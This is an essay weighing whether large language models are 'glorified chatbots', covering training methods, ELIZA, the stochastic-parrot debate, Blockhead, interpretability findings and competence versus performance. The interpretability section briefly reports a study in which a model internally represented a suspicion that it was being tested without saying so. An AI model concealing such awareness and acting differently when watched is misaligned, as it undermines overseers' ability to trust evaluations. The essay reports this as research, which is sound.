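# Are Large Language Models Just Glorified Chatbots? Their Capabilities Compared with Human Ones

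## What a chatbot is and what the phrase "glorified chatbot" claims

A chatbot is a computer program designed to hold a conversation, usually in typed text. Chatbots have existed since the 1960s. The best-known ones today, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that a company trains first to predict the next piece of a text, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units, whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights.

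Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, critics have called large language models (LLMs) glorified chatbots, autocomplete, or parrots. They often mean several things at once: that the system is only something to chat with, that it only predicts words, that it cannot do much, and that it understands nothing. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how an LLM answers a question.

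### From a request to an answer

Suppose somebody types: "How many days is it from 3 March to 19 June?" The right answer is 108.

Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each often a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through its layers to calculate how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Another piece of software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the cycle again. *Large Language Models Are Small-Minded*, a National Interest essay by John Arquilla and Peter Denning from when ChatGPT was new, describes this loop for a network of 96 layers and 175 billion weights. The text is predictable if the software always picks the most likely token, and more varied if it samples more loosely.

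The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he…. The network should rate "deserved" as a likely next word and "grapes" as an unlikely one. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the true next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.11, a probability of 0.25 gives 1.39, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Pretraining lowers the average penalty over a very large body of text.

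A model fresh from pretraining, called a "base model", does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about dates, it may well continue with more questions, as in a school worksheet, because documents that contain one such question often contain several.

To get answers, developers train the model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, which is called instruction training. They usually also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters choose the best of several responses and further training makes responses of that kind more likely. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that both procedures change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the original model does not remain intact beneath the trained behavior.

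Raters' judgments are a poor test of whether 108 is correct, because a confident 107 reads just as well. For problems with a checkable answer, developers can use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts the problem, often many times, and an automatic check compares each result with the known answer. Training then makes the token sequences that led to correct results more probable. Nobody has to write out the working for the model to copy.

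A conversation does not change the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. If the user goes on to ask about the end of June, the software sends the whole exchange back through the model as one long text, and the model continues it. Wisdom of Crowds' *The Death of the Chatbot* describes the bot as "born" anew with each turn.

Engineers call the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and task format its harness. With the right harness, the model can answer the question about dates by writing a line of code that subtracts one date from the other. The harness runs the code and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent is a language model that uses tools in such a loop, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. Counting the days takes one step, but finding every deadline between those two dates in forty contracts and moving each one by a week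 might take a hundred, and nobody would need to chat with the system along the way.

The harness can make a large difference. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark (a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule). Models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The comparison covers more than one model, so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

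### ELIZA, the first chatbot

The phrase "glorified chatbot" invites a comparison with older programs. The earliest well-known one is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published in 1966. ELIZA searched the typed sentence for keywords from a hand-written list. When it found one, it tried to match the sentence to a pattern, such as "I am" followed by any words. It then copied those words, changed "my" to "your" and put the result into a ready-made reply. "I am worried about my exam" could come back as "How long have you been worried about your exam?" In ELIZA's best-known script, which imitated a psychotherapist, the question about dates would have triggered the rule for "how" and produced a reply such as "Why do you ask?" The script could not count days, and somebody would have had to write a rule for that.

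The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, quoted in Communications of the ACM, called ELIZA the direct ancestor of the internet chatbot and dismissed most of its descendants as "keyword-based canned scripts" that are not AI at all. His judgment was fair for programs of that design. Calling an LLM a glorified chatbot groups it with those programs.

LLMs resemble early chatbots such as ELIZA mostly in their text window and in how people react to them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe the "ELIZA effect", in which users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. But ELIZA and an LLM work very differently. An LLM has no list of replies, and no programmer decided in advance which topics it could handle. Freire and colleagues recall Descartes's view that a machine might utter particular words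 in response to particular stimuli, but could never arrange words to suit the endless variety of circumstances that people can respond to. His description fits ELIZA fairly well, but it fits current LLMs poorly.

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whose argument Freire and colleagues discuss, observe that the impression of talking to someone fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with LLMs. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline in long conversations, and that even a consistent performance would not justify the impression, since it might just make the ELIZA effect stronger. I think most readers would agree that they are right about minds, but their point does not apply to abilities, because a count of days can be correct even if the impression of talking to someone is an illusion.

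### Five things called "LLM"

Arguments about what "LLMs" can do often go wrong because people use the term for different things. *The Mimicry Trap*, a paper by Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, lists five things called LLMs. The table shows them alongside the question about dates.

| What people call an "LLM" | What it is | What becomes of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The network after pretraining only | It may continue with more questions |
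| Chat-tuned model | The network after instruction training | It answers from its weights alone |
| Tool-using or agentic system | A model in a harness with tools | It runs a date calculation |
| Human–AI system | A person and a model sharing the work | A clerk takes the answer and checks a calendar |
| Deployed product | A service that may combine several of these | A leave-booking form fills in the number of days |

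Gilestro makes his strongest claims about intelligence for the systems in the last three rows, weaker ones for the chat-tuned model and very few for the base model. A sceptic who types puzzles into a base model and an enthusiast who watches an agent repair software may both accurately report what they saw.

In medicine, the answer to "How good is the LLM at diagnosis?" depends on the choice of row. In a 2024 randomized trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to the model GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. A follow-up trial used the same test cases but had the doctor and the model assess each case separately before the model wrote a synthesis. The doctors' accuracy reached 82–85%,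 against 75% with conventional resources.

The chat window is one way to use a model, and it became the most familiar one partly because of how the technology happened to be presented. The technology analyst Benedict Evans said that the science of LLMs "delivers a chatbot and a chatbot looks like a product" (reposted in Willison, 2024). Olson (2025), in *AI's Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, reported that companies worried about liability and loss of control were dropping the conversational interface. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) argues for non-conversational systems and for AI as modular infrastructure.

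### A short history of the dismissals

"Stochastic parrots" is the oldest of the well-known labels ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors introduced it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. As Lin notes, their paper was a broad critique of the scale of these models, the origin of their data and the harms of synthetic text. Only one part of it argued that the models string words together without regard to what the words stand for. The phrase then spread separately from the paper, alongside "glorified autocomplete", "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web" and "bullshit generators". Lin objects that each began as a limited analogy or argument and became a general theory of what LLMs are.

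The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is a prominent user of the phrase "autocomplete on steroids". In GZERO Media's *Getting to know generative AI with Gary Marcus*, he explained that he means the systems analyse relations between words, not between concepts or things in the world. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) reports that he believes generative AI is too flawed to be transformative. Yet in the same AFP interview, which SpaceWar also carried, he called the systems useful for "auto-complete on steroids: coding, brainstorming, and stuff like that", so his use of the phrase includes a task as substantial as coding.

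Other critics have proposed new names. Arquilla and Denning suggested "statistical model of language", and Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, classes LLMs as "synthetic media generating machines". A name similar to "glorified chatbot" appeared in September 2026, when Klapdor (2026) wrote in *AI is just a Text Processor* that the AI companies had not built intelligence but had "finally built real text processors". He meant it partly as praise. He also recommended the name because it makes fears about AI look more absurd. Arquilla and Denning had similarly pointed out how silly it sounds to say that a statistical model could drive humanity extinct. This kind of argument is weak because a new name can make a worry sound silly without giving any reason to think it mistaken.

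### Four claims in one phrase

The phrase "glorified chatbot" combines at least four claims about an LLM: that it is something you talk to (the interface claim), that it only predicts words (the mechanism claim), that it can do little but talk (the competence claim), and that it understands nothing (the mind claim).

Any one of them can hold while the other three fail:

- Interface: a doctor who answers patients through a chat window is, for those patients, a thing you talk to. She does not work by predicting words, she can do a great deal besides talk, and she understands the questions.
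- Mechanism: a next-token predictor could run inside an unattended system that repairs software all night. Nobody talks to it, and it does far more than talk. Whether it understands anything is a matter of dispute, but the description "predicts tokens" does not by itself rule understanding out.
- Competence: imagine a radio commentator who is hopeless at everything except commentary. Listeners cannot talk to him, he is no word predictor, and he knows what he is describing.
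- Mind: a chess program, on most people's view, understands nothing. It holds no conversations, predicts no words and plays better than any human.

Critics often slide from describing how LLMs work to claiming what they cannot do. In *The AI reasoning myth*, Lisikh calls them "supercharged autocomplete engines" and concludes that they cannot deduce anything. He grants that developers attach calculators and databases, but says these do not repair the underlying architecture. That may matter for judging the bare network, but much less for judging whether the whole system gets the date right. On Pomona College's podcast in 2025, Mikey Dickerson, a former Google employee who had led the United States Digital Service, similarly argued from next-word statistics that LLMs have no internal model of the world, and therefore doubted that larger ones would ever look intelligent.

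Others keep the claims apart. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, accepts that LLMs "certainly do things" but objects to calling this intelligence. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone*, say it is technically inaccurate to describe generative AI as learning, thinking or deciding. Both objections concern how to describe the process, and neither implies that the systems fail at any particular task. Arquilla and Denning, by contrast, make a blunt claim about competence, writing that whatever functions LLMs can perform "are small compared to human capabilities".

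The following sections test the mechanism claim and the competence claim. They discuss the mind claim only where it bears on capability, such as when a critic predicts that a system without understanding will fail at a certain kind of problem. Gilestro offers a reasonable standard for such predictions. The critic should name a test that can be run, accept the same result as evidence in a person or an animal, and set the criterion before seeing the results. This standard would also be useful for enthusiasts' claims.

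### The counter-argument

The case against the label runs in five steps.

1. "Chatbot" names a function, which is to hold a conversation.
2. Systems built on LLMs do much that lies outside this function, such as writing and running programs or operating other software.
3. A name that covers one function of a thing with many functions understates the thing. "Glorified chatbot" therefore understates these systems, even if all of them work by predicting tokens.
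4. LLMs acquire their abilities from text and automatic feedback, without a body or a childhood.
5. Learners that learn in different ways may become good at different things, so the strengths of LLMs may differ from ours.

Klapdor objects to step 2 on the grounds that the prompt, the code that comes back and the summary of a spreadsheet are all text, but text can serve different functions. A court judgment and a shopping list are both text, and a program is text that does something when a computer runs it. Anthony Bucci makes a more troublesome point in a passage quoted by Willison (2023). A calculator has a well-defined set of uses and well-understood behaviour, whereas LLMs behind chatbots have "an open-ended set of unspecified use cases". This breadth counts against the word "chatbot", but it also means that nobody can tell from the design which tasks the system will do reliably, so step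 2 needs evidence for each task.

Step 3 leaves open whether the abilities of LLMs amount to general intelligence. Calling a smartphone a glorified telephone also understates what it can do, but nobody concludes from this that the phone is intelligent.

Step 5 includes the word "may" because different ways of learning can lead to similar abilities, much as squid and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately. The Yale Review contrasts people, who actively seek out information, with "passive predictors of next tokens", and it would be surprising if so large a difference had no effect on what each can do. But only comparing what models and people do well and badly can show whether the difference in learning produced a difference in abilities.

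## Whether predicting the next word limits what a system can do

Many people who call LLMs autocomplete take the label to settle what the systems can do. Lisikh's claim that LLMs cannot deduce anything and Dickerson's doubt that larger ones would ever look intelligent both rest on a short argument:

1. An LLM only predicts the next token.
2. A system that only predicts the next token cannot reason, plan or solve new problems.
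3. Therefore an LLM cannot reason, plan or solve new problems.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. However, "only predicts the next token" can describe the form of a model's output, the goal of its training, or the calculations inside it. As a description of output, it fits every LLM, because even a long proof comes out one token at a time. Producing output this way limits a system very little, since a novelist who types one letter at a time can still plan a plot. The argument therefore has to be about training or the calculations inside the network.

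### What later training rewards

Pretraining fits the first premise well, since its whole goal is to give a high probability to the next token of an existing text. Reinforcement learning has a different goal. Suppose that, among web pages that count the days from 3 March to 19 June, 60% give 107 and 40% give the correct answer, 108, and treat each number as one token. In pretraining, a network gets the lowest average penalty, 0.67, by matching these proportions, with a probability of 0.6 for 107 and 0.4 for 108. A network that gave 108 a probability of 0.99 and 107 a probability of 0.01 would have an average penalty of 2.77, so pretraining would push it away from the right answer.

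Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the opposite effect. If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, the network that copies the web averages 0.4 points per attempt, and the one that favours 108 averages 0.99. At this stage, the network does not have to match the next token of any existing text.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces next-word prediction as the training goal. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that developers use human raters' rankings of responses to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The developers then adjust the LLM to produce responses that score highly. A response can score highly even if nobody has written anything like it.

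In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) think that these methods have made a real difference. They consider "stochastic parrot" a fair description of models with pretraining alone, but not of reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering. Such a model can try one approach, detect an error in its own text and try another.

Writing out the steps also allows longer calculations. In a network of 96 layers, the calculation for one token passes through 96 layers. If the network writes 100 tokens of working, each token can draw on the ones before it, and the chain grows to 9,600 layers. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs, can solve additional classes of problems beyond those they can solve in a single step if they write out their working.

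In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports a common objection from readers of an article by Kelsey Piper. They accepted that LLMs go through this later training, but saw it as extra layers on a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction. They have a point, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already produces at least occasionally, so it depends heavily on what pretraining left in the weights. The first premise is false as a description of how developers train current LLMs, but critics can revise it to say that LLMs owe most of their abilities to next-token prediction. The revised argument then depends on the second premise.

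### Simple goals and complex workings

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that a system lacks an ability because its workings can be described in simpler terms. They apply it to the argument that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token. A piano can produce harmony even though it is a set of hammers that strike strings, and a brain made of cells that signal one another can still think.

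The inference becomes valid if the critic adds evidence that no system fitting that description could have the ability. For example, a pianist cannot make a held note swell, because the string receives no more energy after the hammer strikes it. This argument from mechanism to limit works because it identifies what the mechanism lacks.

Some arguments about the limits of LLMs identify a specific problem. Millière and Buckner point out that GPT-3's software treated the number 940 as one token but split 941 into "9" and "41". They think this explains much of why LLMs can struggle with arithmetic on long numbers. The explanation is specific enough to suggest a remedy, such as splitting numbers differently or giving the model a calculator. Saying that an LLM "only predicts tokens" gives no such guidance, because it doesn't identify what the system lacks.

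Alexander addresses the same mistake by separating what training rewards from what it produces. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but a person working out a sum is not thinking about either, and a monk can use his evolved brain to choose celibacy. Likewise, we cannot tell what calculations a network performs just from knowing that its training rewarded it for predicting tokens. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) make a similar comparison in *Understanding Large Language Models*, where they note that the simple goals of staying alive and reproducing gave rise to animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

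Alexander also compares next-token prediction to predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. He calls the parallel close but inexact. If the theory is right, people also owe much of their reasoning to training in prediction. The comparison with evolution is enough to show that simple goals can have complex results, even if predictive coding is wrong. Neither comparison can show that LLMs have developed anything like human reasoning, although Alexander thinks they probably contain a model of the world, as we do.

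Learning to predict the next word may produce more than word association. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a medical case history, which is harder to predict than to write because the doctor writing it only has to record what happened. After reading that a bat farmer has a cough, a network can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". But to keep improving across many such cases, it would at some point need something like a theory of the disease.

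### Arguments from a model's history

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine a wider family of arguments, which they call the etiological strategy. A critic using this strategy points to how an LLM came about, or how it produces its output, to explain away behaviour that looks intelligent. The paper is mainly about whether LLMs have minds, but it also discusses abilities such as logical reasoning. Two of its four authors work at Google.

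Some critics argue that since token prediction already explains what the model writes, we don't need to suppose that it reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one about tokens is better. Often they do not compete. Completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is…" is both a token-prediction task and a logic task. Similarly, a full account of a woman's nerve cells does not compete with the explanation that she opened the window because she was hot.

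The explanation that a model just predicts tokens is simpler but not clearly better, because it fits any output. Someone who knows only that a model predicts tokens cannot tell whether it will answer 107 or 108 when asked how many days separate two dates, and could explain either answer afterwards as token prediction. The hypothesis that the model has learned to count days is riskier and more useful, because it implies that the model will get other pairs of dates right.

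Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a model's training can sometimes explain away its behaviour. Training text contains many descriptions of pain and joy, which plausibly explains why an LLM can produce such descriptions whether or not it feels anything. A correct solution to a new problem is harder to explain away, because the training text contained no solution to copy.

Other critics argue that the way LLMs are trained rules out certain abilities. In the stochastic parrots paper, Bender and her co-authors claimed that an LLM's text could not be based on a model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a network might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps it predict what they write or earn high scores from a reward model. Finding out whether any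 network has done so requires experiments on trained networks, because facts about the training goal can't settle it.

How a model was built is evidence about it. Gilestro accepts this but asks how much weight that evidence should keep once people have tested the model's behaviour and looked inside. He imagines the same model arriving as a black box from an alien probe, with no record of its construction, and suspects that many readers would then think it more likely to be intelligent.

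### A machine that looks up every answer

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that poses a problem for judging intelligence by behaviour alone. In Millière and Buckner's retelling, a large, clever team with ample time and money prepares the best reply to everything a questioner might type. The machine looks up each input in its memory and prints the stored reply. It converses as well as an adult, but most philosophers deny that it is intelligent. Block used the term "psychologism" for the view that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

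Millière and Buckner propose treating "LLMs are Blockheads" as a null hypothesis, a deflationary explanation that stands until evidence refutes it. The hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously because neural networks can memorise a great deal. Researchers have trained networks to reproduce randomly assigned labels for millions of items, where there was no rule to learn. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, The New York Times documented cases in which LLMs reproduced long passages of copyrighted text word for word.

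A complete table of answers is nevertheless impossible. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of exactly 100 tokens. The number of possible prompts is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹,

or about 10⁴⁷⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a large LLM has something like 10¹² weights.

Most of those prompts are gibberish, so it is fairer to count only the ones that make sense. Suppose only two tokens would be sensible at each position, which is surely an underestimate. That still leaves 2¹⁰⁰ prompts, or about 10³⁰, and a model with 10¹² weights would have to store about 10¹⁸ answers in each weight.

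LLMs are also too small to hold all the text they learned from, so they must compress what they learn. Gilestro estimates that Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, while its training text took up 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much. He cautions that a model can still memorise particular passages and test questions, and that compression does not amount to understanding, since an ordinary file-compression program shrinks text without understanding it.

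The arithmetic rules out a table of stored answers, but it does not show that a model reasons. ELIZA had no such table either, and it could reply to any sentence using a short list of rules. An LLM could in principle be a far larger and more varied collection of rules that are just as shallow.

A defender of Block can also reply that size does not matter, because his machine is a thought experiment meant to show that two systems could behave identically although only one of them was intelligent. That point does not depend on whether anybody could build the machine. Gilestro says that Block's objection fails because the table could not be built in practice. This is a good answer to someone who claims that LLMs are such tables, but it does not refute Block's claim about what intelligence is.

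Block's thought experiment bears on whether LLMs have minds, but it does not support the claim that they cannot do things. By design, his machine answers every question as well as a person would. If it existed, it could count days and write working programs without being intelligent. The next-token argument infers a lack of ability from an unintelligent mechanism, but Block's machine would have the ability despite such a mechanism.

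An LLM that has seen a test's questions in training may score full marks and then fail the next test, like a student who found the answer key online. Testers therefore need new questions. They can also look for the steps between the question and the answer.

### Evidence from inside models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which calculations a trained network performs. Because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, they look for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a single concept. For a given prompt, they then graph which features influence which others on the way to the output. They have to label and group the features by hand.

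Keller and Eisenmann review work of this kind that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. Ameisen's team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed that features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which the prompt did not mention, and those led to Austin. A model that relied on word association might have gone straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

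Ameisen and colleagues also studied how LLMs write rhyming poetry and, according to Keller and Eisenmann, found that a model identifies the rhyme pattern and candidate rhyme words before it begins a new line. This bears on the second premise because it shows a simple form of planning in a system that produces one token at a time. The plan covers only a line of verse, so the finding does not show that the model can plan a week's work.

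Alexander describes another Anthropic experiment, on how Claude predicts where a line of text should break. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. To do this correctly, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that count with the expected line length. The researchers found that Claude represents these counts as positions along spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves.

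Earlier experiments on small networks give clearer results because researchers can examine them more fully. Gilestro cites 2023 work by Nanda and colleagues on a network trained in clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 is 2 on a twelve-hour clock. The network first memorised its examples and later developed a general method based on trigonometry, which in effect turns numbers into angles and adds the angles.

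He also cites experiments on models of the world. Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then recovered an accurate picture of the board from its internal activity. When they altered this internal representation, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Gurnee and Tegmark found the latitudes and longitudes of cities represented inside Llama-2 models, which learned from text rather than maps. These results contradict the claim that LLMs have no internal model of the world, but they do not show how complete or reliable such models are.

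With newer methods, researchers try to translate a network's activity into words. Gilestro reports that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) trained a system to describe patterns of activity inside a model. When they used its descriptions to alter the activity, the model's behaviour changed as predicted. Some descriptions showed the model representing a suspicion that somebody was testing it, although its output did not mention this.

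This evidence has limits. Keller and Eisenmann warn that tracing features works only for some types of prompt, because many features have no clear interpretation. They also describe a 2023 attempt to use GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. GPT-4's explanations matched the behaviour of over a thousand neurons well, but failed for the vast majority. Gilestro notes that researchers still dispute the main methods. A sceptic can also argue that networks develop such representations only because they help with prediction.

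That last reply is probably true, but accepting it means giving up the second premise. If a network develops intermediate steps because they help it predict, then predicting tokens does not prevent a system from working in steps. One clear case is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, even if researchers can trace only a small part of what the network does. But it is little evidence of how often the network works this way, or whether it will on a harder problem.

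### What would change a sceptic's mind

Gilestro thinks that no evidence of this sort could change some sceptics' minds, and he calls their position the mimicry trap. They start out convinced that a certain kind of thing cannot have an ability. When it does something that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, they reclassify the evidence as imitation and keep their conviction. Any one of these moves can be reasonable, but sceptics go wrong when they reclassify evidence so that no possible result could count against their conviction.

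Gilestro, who studies insects, cites an experiment in which bumblebees learned to roll a ball to a target by watching another bee do it. The observers then rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen the other bee move one that was farther away. This looks like more than copying, but he reports that critics still attribute such findings to reflexes and simple rules.

He proposes a "concession test" to detect the trap. Sceptics imagine that LLMs keep improving as they have over the past five years, until they match or exceed human experts on new kinds of task, and then say at what point they would concede that this is no longer mimicry. Their answer has to meet his standard for sceptics' predictions, described in the previous section.

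Gilestro also puts the problem in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an LLM has "real" reasoning, but defines real reasoning so that it has no observable effects. Every experimental result is then equally likely whether or not the LLM has it, so the probability stays at 10% after any number of experiments. Scientists often posit things they cannot see, such as electrons, but electrons affect what instruments record.

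His main example is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes AI as "agency without intelligence". As Gilestro reconstructs the argument, Floridi defines intelligence as the processing of meanings, says that LLMs process only the form of text, and concludes that they lack intelligence however well they perform. Floridi accepts that LLMs' output can often be indistinguishable from a human's. His argument may matter a great deal for the mind claim, but it gives no reason to expect LLMs to fail at any task.

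A sceptic who fails the concession test because they cannot name a decisive experiment may still be right, since people can suspect a real difference before they know how to measure it. The test is also fair only if enthusiasts have to take it too. Gilestro begins to apply it to them when he asks which failures would justify lowering our estimate of a system's intelligence.

He also describes what he considers the strongest sceptical position, which is to accept the evidence from inside models and reject the next-token argument, but deny that LLMs are intelligent in the sense that matters. Possible grounds include that LLMs have no body, no goals of their own, no part in social practices such as promising, and no sense of being answerable to rules of correct speech. Lacking these matters more for agency and meaning than for success at a given task.

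Three other grounds bear more directly on capability:

- **Grounding:** an LLM's words have no causal connection to perception and action.
- **Training:** learning to predict what people write may produce a simulator of conversation and not something that takes part in one.
- **Evaluation:** tests may reward fluency and good exam technique instead of the ability they are supposed to measure.

Gilestro regards the arguments about grounding and training as open questions that experiments could help answer. He accepts that tests can mislead, but objects when critics use this to dismiss every possible test.

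### The parrot view at its strongest

Defenders of the parrot view can drop the claim that token prediction makes reasoning impossible and instead argue that text is a poor source for certain kinds of knowledge. In 2025 Floridi and colleagues argued that LLMs get around the problem of connecting words to things without solving it. A model can use connections that the writers of its training text already made. This works well for situations that people have often written about, but might work badly for others.

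Felin and Holweg, whose 2024 paper Kempt and Lavie discuss, distinguish computation, which relates inputs to outputs, from causal reasoning. People have theories about what causes what, which lead them to expect some things and rule out others. Felin and Holweg argue that LLMs have data but no such theories. An LLM will therefore not distinguish two problems that have similar wording but different causes, and it may give the familiar answer to both.

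Van Rooij and colleagues (2024), whom Kempt and Lavie also discuss, go further and offer a mathematical proof that re-creating human-like cognition with computers would require impossible resources, even under idealised conditions. The proof is weaker evidence about current LLMs than it may seem, because proofs of this type usually show only that no method can handle every instance of a problem within reasonable limits. For example, finding the shortest delivery route is intractable in general, but companies routinely plan good routes.

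Kempt and Lavie reply to both groups that reasoning models can correct themselves and may be capable of more than these critics think. They argue that an LLM's output is not fundamentally worse just because it is fundamentally different from human speech. They also worry that the word "parrot" leads the public to underestimate the risks of LLMs, but this concerns the label's effects, not its accuracy. Still, they accept much of the critics' account, describing LLM reasoning as brittle because it lacks grounding and common sense.

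Pretraining gives little reward for modeling a rare situation correctly, which supports the critics here. Suppose that in a certain kind of situation a shallow association gives the true next token a probability of 0.25, while a correct model of the situation would give it 0.9. The correct model lowers the penalty on that token from 1.39 to 0.11. This reduces the average penalty by about 0.013 if one token in a hundred is of this kind, but by only about 0.0000013 if one in a million is. Reinforcement learning can add pressure to learn the correct model, but verifiable rewards require problems with answers that a program can check.

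This version of the parrot view predicts that LLMs will be least reliable on unusual problems, especially those that resemble common ones but differ in a detail that changes the answer. This claim is much weaker than the original argument's because it replaces "cannot" with "less reliable". It also passes Gilestro's test, since anyone can write such problems and give them to both people and models. Critics have often done this, and their case now rests largely on the models' mistakes they have collected.

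## Whether strange mistakes show that an ability is missing

Many of the mistakes critics have collected involve questions a child could answer. In 2024, for example, most LLMs gave two as the number of r's in "strawberry", which has three. A critic may conclude that such a system cannot really count or reason, and that its successes elsewhere came from memory.

Grzankowski and colleagues call this form of argument the robustness strategy. They compare it to the case of a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests from other teachers. The tutor starts to suspect that she cheated, or that he reused old questions and she memorised the answers. The argument has three steps:

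1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed on any type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on a task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

A strange mistake should at most make us less confident that a model has an ability. How much less depends on how often a model with the ability would fail anyway. Suppose you are 50% confident that a model can reason, and that a certain puzzle is failed by 30% of models that can reason and 90% of those that cannot. After one failure, your confidence should drop to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.45), or 25%. But if an obstacle unrelated to reasoning makes both kinds of model fail 90% of the time, your confidence should stay at 50%.

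### Competence and performance

Psychologists and linguists describe such obstacles using a standard distinction between competence and performance, which goes back to Noam Chomsky's work in 1965. Competence is an ability a system has, and performance is what it shows on a given occasion. A student who knows the material may still fail a test because of nerves. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

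Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply this distinction to LLMs almost entirely in one direction, asking whether a good score hides a lack of competence but seldom whether a bad score hides competence. Without a good reason for the difference, this suggests anthropocentric bias, which means judging LLMs by human standards without justifying their use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens this bias to what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial" in the study of animals.

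One form of the bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a model's success because the model reached it in a way that humans don't. A network that adds any two numbers correctly can add, even if no person uses its method. "Auxiliary oversight", the form that matters for strange mistakes, is to assume that a failure always shows that the model lacks the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe several other possible causes of failure.

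A model may fail a test because the test demands more than the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) compared two ways of testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar. They asked the model which of two numbered sentences is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they checked which sentence the model rated as more probable. Models often did better on the direct check of probabilities, so some had picked up the grammar but could not show it when asked. Comparisons with people can go wrong in the same way. In a 2022 experiment on deeply nested sentences, people outperformed models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen (2023) gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better.

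A model may also do too little calculation before it answers. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations as many times as the researchers choose. They gave it a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because the … were too big. With the same weights throughout, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

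Finally, one process inside a network can interfere with another. In the network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic, memorised answers were still spoiling results on new sums after the general method had developed. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a stranger case, which it attributes to the data used in later training. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It rejected most of the small sums researchers tested in this form, although it evidently had the right totals.

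All this shows that a failure can have another cause. Whether it did has to be settled case by case.

### The letters in "strawberry"

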